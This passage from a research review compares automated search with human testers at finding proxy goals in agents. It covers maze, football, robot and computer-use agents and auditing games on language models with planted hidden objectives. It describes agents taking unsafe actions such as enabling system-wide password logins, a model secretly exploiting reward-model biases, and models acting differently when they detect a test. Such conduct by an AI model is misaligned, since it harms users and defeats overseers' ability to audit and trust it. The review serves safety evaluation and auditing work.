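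This assumes that the agent always acts optimally and that the tester can see what it would do in every state. It also allows a single action to move the agent from one side of a maze to the other, which is impossible in a maze with ordinary walls and corridors.

For more realistic cases, Amin and Singh propose a greedy search. It looks for the environment that would eliminate the most remaining reward functions if the agent gave its least informative response. They tested an approximate version on simulated agents in 10-by-10 mazes, where one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. After 25 mazes, the largest error in any square's estimated reward averaged 0.27 with the greedy search and 0.97 with the better of two random methods. The greedy search matched 0.97 after 16 mazes. With a single maze, the error was above 5 for every combination of maze and settings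 they tried.

Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the environment T that solves

max over T of min over π of E[V*(R, T) − V(π, R, T)]

E is the average over the reward functions R that are still plausible, V* is the best possible return under R, and V is the return of a policy π. The search therefore looks for an environment in which even the policy that best compromises between the plausible rewards would, on average, fall far short of the best possible return. Like a search for high regret, it avoids unsolvable mazes. It also ignores differences between rewards that would not affect behaviour in any available environment.

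In one experiment, an expert went to the nearest of three goal squares while avoiding lava, and the program could add, remove or move obstacles. After three rounds of two demonstrations each, the program had located all three goals. Repeating the same maze revealed only the nearest goal. Random mazes also failed to reveal all three, and some were unsolvable.

The advantage was less consistent in harder control tasks. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained new policies on the inferred rewards and tested them in unfamiliar environments, on a scale where 0 matches random actions and 100 matches the expert. Choosing the demonstration environments by search scored 71 in a continuous maze, compared with 53 for random choice. For a simulated swimmer, the scores were 69 and 53. Random choice scored slightly higher for two other simulated bodies (56 against 52, and 40 against 35), but these differences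 are within or close to the experimental error.

When changing the environment is impractical, a tester can change where the agent starts. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) chooses starting points for demonstrations by expected information gain, the same score as in the mouse example. For instance, a grid might contain mud, water and lava whose rewards are unknown. Starting the demonstrator where it must choose between them can reveal more than starting it where the best route avoids all three.

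These methods were designed to learn from an expert, but they could also be applied to a frozen agent. However, they generally assume that the demonstrator acts nearly optimally for one fixed reward, whereas the mouse that Mini and colleagues studied switched between the cheese and the corner. The maze experiments also attach rewards to fixed squares, which can represent a corner but not cheese that moves from level to level. To separate the two goals, the tester would have to define rewards in terms of features such as position, colour and object type, and could identify only goals that those features can describe.

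## Has automated search found proxies that people would have missed?

No published study appears to have shown that automated search found a proxy goal people would have missed. Abdel Sadek and colleagues chose their proxies before the search began, so their experiments cannot test this. A convincing case would need a failure that nobody had planted, tests showing that the agent was competently pursuing another goal, and evidence that people who had looked for such goals in the same agent had missed this one. Researchers have found many unplanted failures in frozen agents, but they have rarely tested whether a different goal explained them. The best evidence about goals comes from a language model in which researchers planted one.

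### Early searches on frozen agents

The 2018 experiments by Uesato and colleagues show how easily random testing can miss a failure. Random testing typically took about 77 hours to make the simulated human body fall once. The guided search took about 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the network that predicted failures. The researchers also tried to rank 50 versions of the agent by reliability. In random testing, 36 of the 50 never fell, so a tester could not have told those 36 apart. The guided method picked a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing picked.

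Retesting known failures could not replace a search for new ones. When the researchers reran the starting positions that had led to falls during training, one of five agents no longer fell from any of them, but it still fell from other positions.

However, falls and collisions are failures of skill. The researchers also compared their search only with random testing and reruns of known failures, not with human testers. They restricted the search to starting positions and tracks that random testing could have produced. A search on CoinRun with the same restriction could not move the coin.

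In 2024, Samvelyan and colleagues called the results of their search on the football agent TiZero "previously unnoticed vulnerabilities", and *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* repeats the phrase. Besides the offside passes and own goals, the researchers found that TiZero's players sprint all the time and try to block opponents instead of tackling them. In one level, an opponent moving slowly with the ball got past three defenders and scored. TiZero also shot from narrow angles and kept the ball when a teammate was better placed. In about 70% of the final levels, a reference policy scored against TiZero within 128 steps, whereas a full match lasts 3,000.

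Some of these habits could come from a proxy goal. A team that sprints constantly and seldom passes might be trying to carry the ball forward as fast as possible, which would often help it win. Samvelyan and colleagues did not test this or any other alternative goal, and they did not ask people to look for weaknesses without the search. Since TiZero sprints throughout, someone watching an ordinary match might well have noticed that habit. The search selected the levels, and the researchers identified the patterns by watching the highest-scoring ones.

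### A search over scenes for robot policies

Q-DEG, a 2026 method by Zhao and colleagues, searches a much larger variety of conditions. It tests vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The researchers tested three such models (π0-FAST, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5) on ten simulated pick-and-place tasks. All three succeeded more than 96% of the time on the unmodified tasks.

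A cycle of the search works like this:

1. The program proposes eight scenes by drawing 25 numbers for each from a probability distribution. These set the positions of the objects, the position and angle of the camera, the position of the light, and the colours of the background and reflections.
2. It repairs scenes that contradict the instruction. If the robot has to pick up the bowl next to the plate and the two are far apart, an optimizer moves the objects as little as possible until they are close together.
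3. It runs the policy four times in each scene and records the failure rate. If all four runs fail, it sets the score to 0.
4. It records the policy's activations at the start of each run, in the last layer before the one that produces actions. It averages these and compresses them into two numbers, which place the scene in one cell of a 100-by-100 grid.
5. It compares the failure rate with a threshold for that cell, which rises gradually as the search finds failures there. Later proposals shift towards scenes that beat their threshold, with a penalty for scenes that needed repair.

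The repair step addresses a problem that affects any search with a fixed success test. The search could otherwise count a failure in a scene where no bowl is next to the plate and the instruction makes no sense. The repair still allows a bowl and a plate to move across the table together, so the search can produce scenes that would expose a robot that always reaches for the same spot.

Measuring diversity in the policy's own activations means nobody has to decide in advance which differences between scenes matter. But the activations come from the start of the run, before the arm moves. Two scenes in which the arm goes to different wrong objects could therefore fall in the same cell, and a single proxy could fill many cells. The two numbers also capture only about half of the variation in the activations.

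Zhao and colleagues compared Q-DEG with random scenes close to the original tasks and with a search that maximized only the failure rate. Each method had 3,200 runs, enough for 800 scenes. All three methods found hundreds of scenes where a policy failed on some runs and succeeded on others. Q-DEG's scenes were the most varied for every policy, as measured by comparing images of them with a separate vision network. The failure-only search generally found about as many scenes, but they clustered around a few arrangements. For π0.5, the hardest policy to make fail, Q-DEG also found more scenes than the failure-only search.

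Drawing scenes uniformly from the whole permitted range worked badly. On average, it produced 0 usable scenes for π0-FAST, 29 for OpenVLA-OFT and 179 for π0.5. Most of the other scenes were unusable because the policies failed every run in them.

The researchers then trained each policy further on its own successful runs. The table gives success rates averaged over four test sets, one made up of the original tasks and one of scenes held back from each of the three methods.

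| Policy | Before further training | Random scenes | Failure-only search | Q-DEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | 52.2% | 49.4% | 45.5% | 56.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 61.4% | 70.1% | 64.8% | 79.2% |
| π0.5 | 67.2% | 68.7% | 79.1% | 80.9% |

The effect varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. On the scenes held back from Q-DEG, training with Q-DEG raised π0.5's success rate from 38.0% to 81.8%, but raised π0-FAST's only from 54.8% to 56.1%. It also reduced success on the original tasks by 2.4 to 7.2 percentage points. Both alternatives caused larger drops, with one exception: training with random scenes reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success by only 1.4 points.

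### Did the robots have another goal?

Zhao and colleagues did not test whether the policies were competently pursuing another goal in any of these failures. Their most suggestive evidence comes from trials on a physical robot arm, which had to reach either a bowl in the centre of a table or a bowl next to a plate. In failed trials, the gripper often ended up in the same wrong place. Before the extra training, the policy frequently moved to an empty area to the upper right of the bowl beside the plate. After training on scenes from the failure-only search, it often stopped to the lower right instead. The researchers attribute these clusters to spatial patterns the policies learned from their training data.

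A robot that reaches for where the bowl used to be would resemble the mouse that runs to the corner. But the policy might instead have misjudged the bowl's position because real camera images differ from simulated ones. A tester could distinguish these explanations by moving the bowl and the plate 20 centimetres to the left. A robot whose goal is a location would go to the same place as before, while a robot that misjudges positions would probably miss the bowl by about the same distance as before. Even if the robot's goal did prove to be a location, the search would not have found this proxy, because the researchers saw the clusters in a plot of ordinary trials.

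Q-DEG's scoring rule also has the same blind spot as several regret estimators, because it gives 0 to any scene where every run fails. A scene where the robot goes to the wrong place 95% of the time has about an 81% chance of scoring 0. The rule makes sense for Zhao and colleagues' purpose, since they needed successful runs for the robot to imitate, but a tester looking for proxies would have to drop it.

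### Harmless instructions that lead to unsafe actions

Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, searched for failures in agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Their method, AutoElicit, varies the user's instruction and leaves the original task's files and programs unchanged. It searches a level space only if the instruction counts as part of the level.

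AutoElicit starts from a harmless task. A language model looks at the task and the initial screen, proposes a plausible harm, and rewords the instruction to make that harm more likely without asking for it. Other models reject wordings that are unrealistic or that request the harm. The agent then carries out the instruction, and an automatic evaluator examines what it did. If the evaluator finds no harm, a language model revises the wording and the agent tries again, for up to ten rounds. In one case, an agent asked to set up a restricted user account enabled password logins for the whole system, which made the computer easier to attack.

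The researchers prepared 361 starting points from 66 tasks. The table gives the share that led to unsafe behaviour, according to the automatic evaluator, when GPT-5 revised the wording.

| Agent | Tasks in the operating system | Tasks across several applications |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 72.5% | 60.8% |
| Operator | 81.6% | 67.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 85.0% | 86.7% |

The figures for Opus come from a sample of 60 starting points in each group, so they are not directly comparable with the others. (The paper's prose swaps the two Opus figures.)

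People confirmed fewer successes than the evaluator counted. The researchers ran Opus on the 30 operating-system starting points that had led to the most severe harm with Haiku. With GPT-5 revising, the evaluator counted successes on 93.3% of them, and people confirmed successes on 56.7%. For tasks across several applications, the evaluator counted 90% and people confirmed 80%. In a broader check, people agreed with 79.5% of the evaluator's reports of harm and with 98% of the 50 "harmless" classifications they reviewed.

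Repeated attempts may also explain some of the successes. For Haiku and Operator, Jones and colleagues kept only tasks that had caused no harm in five runs with the original wording. A task that causes harm in 10% of runs would pass this filter 59% of the time. Ten more runs with the same wording would then cause harm at least once 65% of the time. Running the original instruction ten more times as a control would show how much the rewording contributed.

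The study comes closer to separating a wrong goal from a lack of skill than the robot and football searches do. Jones and colleagues exclude simple errors, such as clicking the wrong button, and require coordinated action towards a harmful outcome. They check this mostly by reading the agent's written reasoning, which they acknowledge may not reflect how it reached its decision. Operator does not show its reasoning, so they judge it by its actions alone.

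Deliberate action in one run is still weak evidence of a proxy goal. The agent that enabled password logins had misread an ambiguous request and thought the change was necessary. It might do the right thing if the user added a sentence of explanation. Jones and colleagues also used a language model to group 437 successful instructions for Haiku into 29 clusters. In one recurring pattern, vague requests to clean up led to overly broad deletions. A tester could turn this pattern into a candidate goal, such as removing as many files as the wording allows, and predict what the agent would delete in new tasks. Accurate predictions would be much better evidence of a proxy goal if the agent could also follow a narrower request.

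People also suggested many of the problems this search looked for. The language model drew on templates of common harms and a list of known weaknesses, such as instructions that leave out a safety requirement. AutoElicit can try many more variations of a suspected problem than a person could, but it is less clear that it can find a kind of problem people had not considered.

### Planted goals in language models

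In an auditing game, one group of researchers trains a model with a hidden defect and another group tries to identify it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues planted a goal in a model and took unusual care to show that the model had learned it. They first trained a language model on invented documents about reward models, the networks that score answers during training in place of people. The documents attributed 52 biases to reward models, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate.

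The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases. It also exploited the other five, as well as further biases that it read about in invented news articles during the test. The assumption that the model's goal was to do whatever reward models favour therefore predicted behaviour that training had never rewarded. Similar tests on the football agent or the robots would have shown whether their failures came from a common goal.

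Four human teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this. Three had access to its training data and uncovered its hidden goal after about 1.5, 10 and 31 researcher-hours. All three found the invented documents, which made up one in 10,000 of the texts in the sample they received. The fourth team could only send the model messages, and failed after more than 70 researcher-hours. People can uncover a hidden goal quickly if the training data mentions it, but a tester who has only a frozen agent has the same limited access as the fourth team.

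In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported results for an automated investigator on the same game. The investigator was a language model that could question the target, search the training data and examine the target's activations. It succeeded in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on early hypotheses, so the researchers ran many investigators in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

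This is the closest thing to a direct comparison between people and automation. All three human teams with access to the training data succeeded. If each team had a 13% chance of success, all three would succeed about 0.2% of the time. With a 42% chance, they would do so about 7% of the time, so the result is only weak evidence that people did better than the pooled automated investigators.

The number of successful teams also depends on an unplanned decision. Marks and colleagues originally formed one team that could use a particular tool for examining the model's activations. One member solved the game in 90 minutes, before most of the others had woken up, and the researchers then split the team in two. Without the split there would have been two successes, which would happen about 18% of the time if each team had a 42% chance. Anthropic also used this game while developing the investigator,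 an advantage the human teams did not have. Neither the investigator nor the human teams were looking for a goal that had not been planted.

### Auditing tools in 2026

Later work has tested automated investigators on many more planted behaviours, but has not compared them with human investigators. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Many of these behaviours, such as flattering the user or becoming more cheerful as the conversation goes on, are habits rather than goals. An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 could make ten guesses about each model's hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any of them was right.

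The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with an ordinary chat interface. The best extra tool, which used another model to write many different openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. For the type of model that was hardest to audit, the average success rate over all tools was 22.2%. A stronger investigator might do better on all of these.

One of the tools gave the investigator results from Petri, an open-source program that Anthropic released in October 2025. In Petri, one language model holds simulated conversations with the target, following a short written instruction called a seed, and another scores the transcripts for troubling behaviour. The investigator succeeded in 30.9% of runs with these results, slightly less often than without them. With them, it found the habit of deferring to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them, but found excessive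 concern for animal welfare in 37, compared with 60. Sheshadri and colleagues attribute the lower success rate to the standard seeds, which covered a fairly narrow set of situations, and to the investigator's tendency to follow up Petri's suggestions instead of exploring for itself.

Petri's summaries accurately described the model that became more and more cheerful, but the investigator mistook this for sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A search over mazes could fail in the same way if the program finds a revealing level but the tester misreads it.

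People still decide much of what Petri explores. Version 2.0, from January 2026, came with 181 seeds, 70 of them new. According to Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), most of the work on new seeds goes into brainstorming possible behaviours and situations, with ideas from real incidents, other research and colleagues. But the conversations can go in directions that nobody planned.

A companion tool, *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), measures how often a behaviour named by the researcher occurs, using many scenarios that it writes itself. It distinguished models with a planted behaviour from ordinary ones in nine of ten cases. In the tenth, the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the one instructed to do so. On 40 transcripts, the best judging model's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with human scores. Bloom could therefore help to confirm a suspected proxy, but someone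 has to name the behaviour first.

Unlike maze agents, language models can often recognize a test and behave differently. Changes in Petri 2.0 reduced how often Claude models did so by a median of 47.3%. The changes also made some temptations less obvious, and several models then seemed to overlook them. Petri 3.0 followed in May 2026, when Anthropic handed the project to the nonprofit Meridian Labs (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). This version incorporates Bloom. An add-on described in Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* tests models inside the coding programs people use, with those programs' real instructions and tools.

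Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute uses it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. These audits look for behaviour that nobody planted, so they could in principle discover an unknown proxy. An earlier red-teaming agent at Anthropic found seven of ten planted behaviours. It also found an unplanted one, the "spiritual bliss" state, in which a model drifts into euphoric spiritual talk during long conversations. This was a surprise, but drifting towards a topic is not the same as pursuing a goal. People also had to read the many transcripts the agent flagged.

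### What each study can show

The table sorts the studies by whether researchers planted the failure and how they tested for a goal.

| Study | Planted? | Test for another goal | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | No | None | Random testing and reruns of known failures |
| Samvelyan and colleagues | No | None | Random search |
| Zhao and colleagues | No | None | Random and failure-only search |
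| Jones and colleagues | No | Written reasoning, where available | Other automatic methods |
| Marks and colleagues | Yes | Behaviour that training never rewarded | Human teams with different access |
| Anthropic (automated investigator) | Yes | Same model as Marks and colleagues | Earlier human teams, with unequal effort |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Yes | None beyond checking the planted behaviour | Other automated tools |

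None of them gave people and a search the same agent, with a proxy unknown to both, and counted what each side found.

### A fair comparison with human testers

Such an experiment would need three separate groups. One would train the agents and define the level space, and the other two, human testers and search operators, would try to find the proxies. The level space should include many parameters unrelated to any proxy, so that its parameters don't reveal the proxies. Some agents should have no proxy, to measure how often the testers and operators each report one by mistake.

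Both sides should get the same number of episodes and working hours. The hours on the search side have to include setting up the search and studying its output, since otherwise the search would appear to need no human effort. The organizers should also report the cost of computation. Both sides should have the same access to training data, given how much it helped the teams in Marks and colleagues' game.

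To count as a find, a failing level should come with a candidate goal and predictions of what the agent will do in new levels. Judges who do not know which side made the submission would then test these predictions by running the agent, using the same controls for missing skills and a threshold they fixed beforehand. If the search produces 300 levels in which a mouse gets stuck and the human testers produce one accurate description of the corner proxy, the human testers should win.

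The experiment would have to be much larger than a game with four teams. If people found the proxy in 30% of the agents that have one and the search independently found it in 50%, a standard paired test would need about 96 such agents for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Training them would take 64 hours on one graphics processor at 40 minutes per agent, the time Abdel Sadek and colleagues needed for a run on random levels in the cheese games. Human testing would take 384 working hours at four hours per agent.

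The agents would also need to have many different proxies. A tester who had found one mouse that runs to the corner would check the corner first in the next maze, so each tester should encounter each proxy only once. Anthropic points out a similar problem with auditing games, which people cannot play again once they know the answer.

Planted proxies make it easy to count how many both people and the search missed, but they may differ from proxies that arise by accident. For agents trained without a planned proxy, the organizers could estimate the total from the overlap between the two sets of findings, as ecologists estimate animal populations by catching animals, releasing them and counting how many they catch again. If people confirm 12 proxies, the search confirms 15, and 6 are the same, the estimated total is 12 × 15 / 6, or 30. Together they would have found 21 and missed about 9. The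 estimate is too low if some proxies are easier than others for both to find, which seems likely.

### Which side should do better?

The main reason to expect automated search to find proxies that people would miss is that it can try combinations no person would think of. For example, a robot might reach for the wrong object only when the light is low and the camera is slightly to the left, and a person would have little reason to test that combination. Testing just two values for each of Q-DEG's 25 parameters in every combination would take more than 33 million scenes. A search cannot run that many, but it can use the results of a few hundred to choose which scenes to try next.

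People can find a proxy without running the agent. Someone who notices that the coin is always at the right-hand end of the training levels knows to move it, and needs only a few levels to check. The successful teams in Marks and colleagues' game also relied on what they found in the training data. A search that scores levels only by return doesn't use information about the training data, although a language model that writes or selects levels could.

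The search also depends on people to choose the level space, and they may already have a proxy in mind when they do. In a comparison, a separate group should therefore define the level space. The result would still apply only to level spaces like the ones that group chose.

After the search, people have to separate any failures that expose a proxy from a much larger number of ordinary ones. Suppose a search returns 300 failing levels, 3 of which expose a proxy. If a tester needs ten minutes per level, examining them all would take 50 hours, far more than the four hours per agent in the experiment above. Grouping similar failures would help only if it kept the levels that expose a proxy apart from the rest.

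The experiment should therefore include a third group of testers who can use the search, read the training data and choose what to vary. Anthropic has already run a blind game in which a human auditor and an automated agent worked together to identify three sabotaging models among five. To measure what the search adds, the organizers would have to compare such pairs with people who have the same number of hours but no search.
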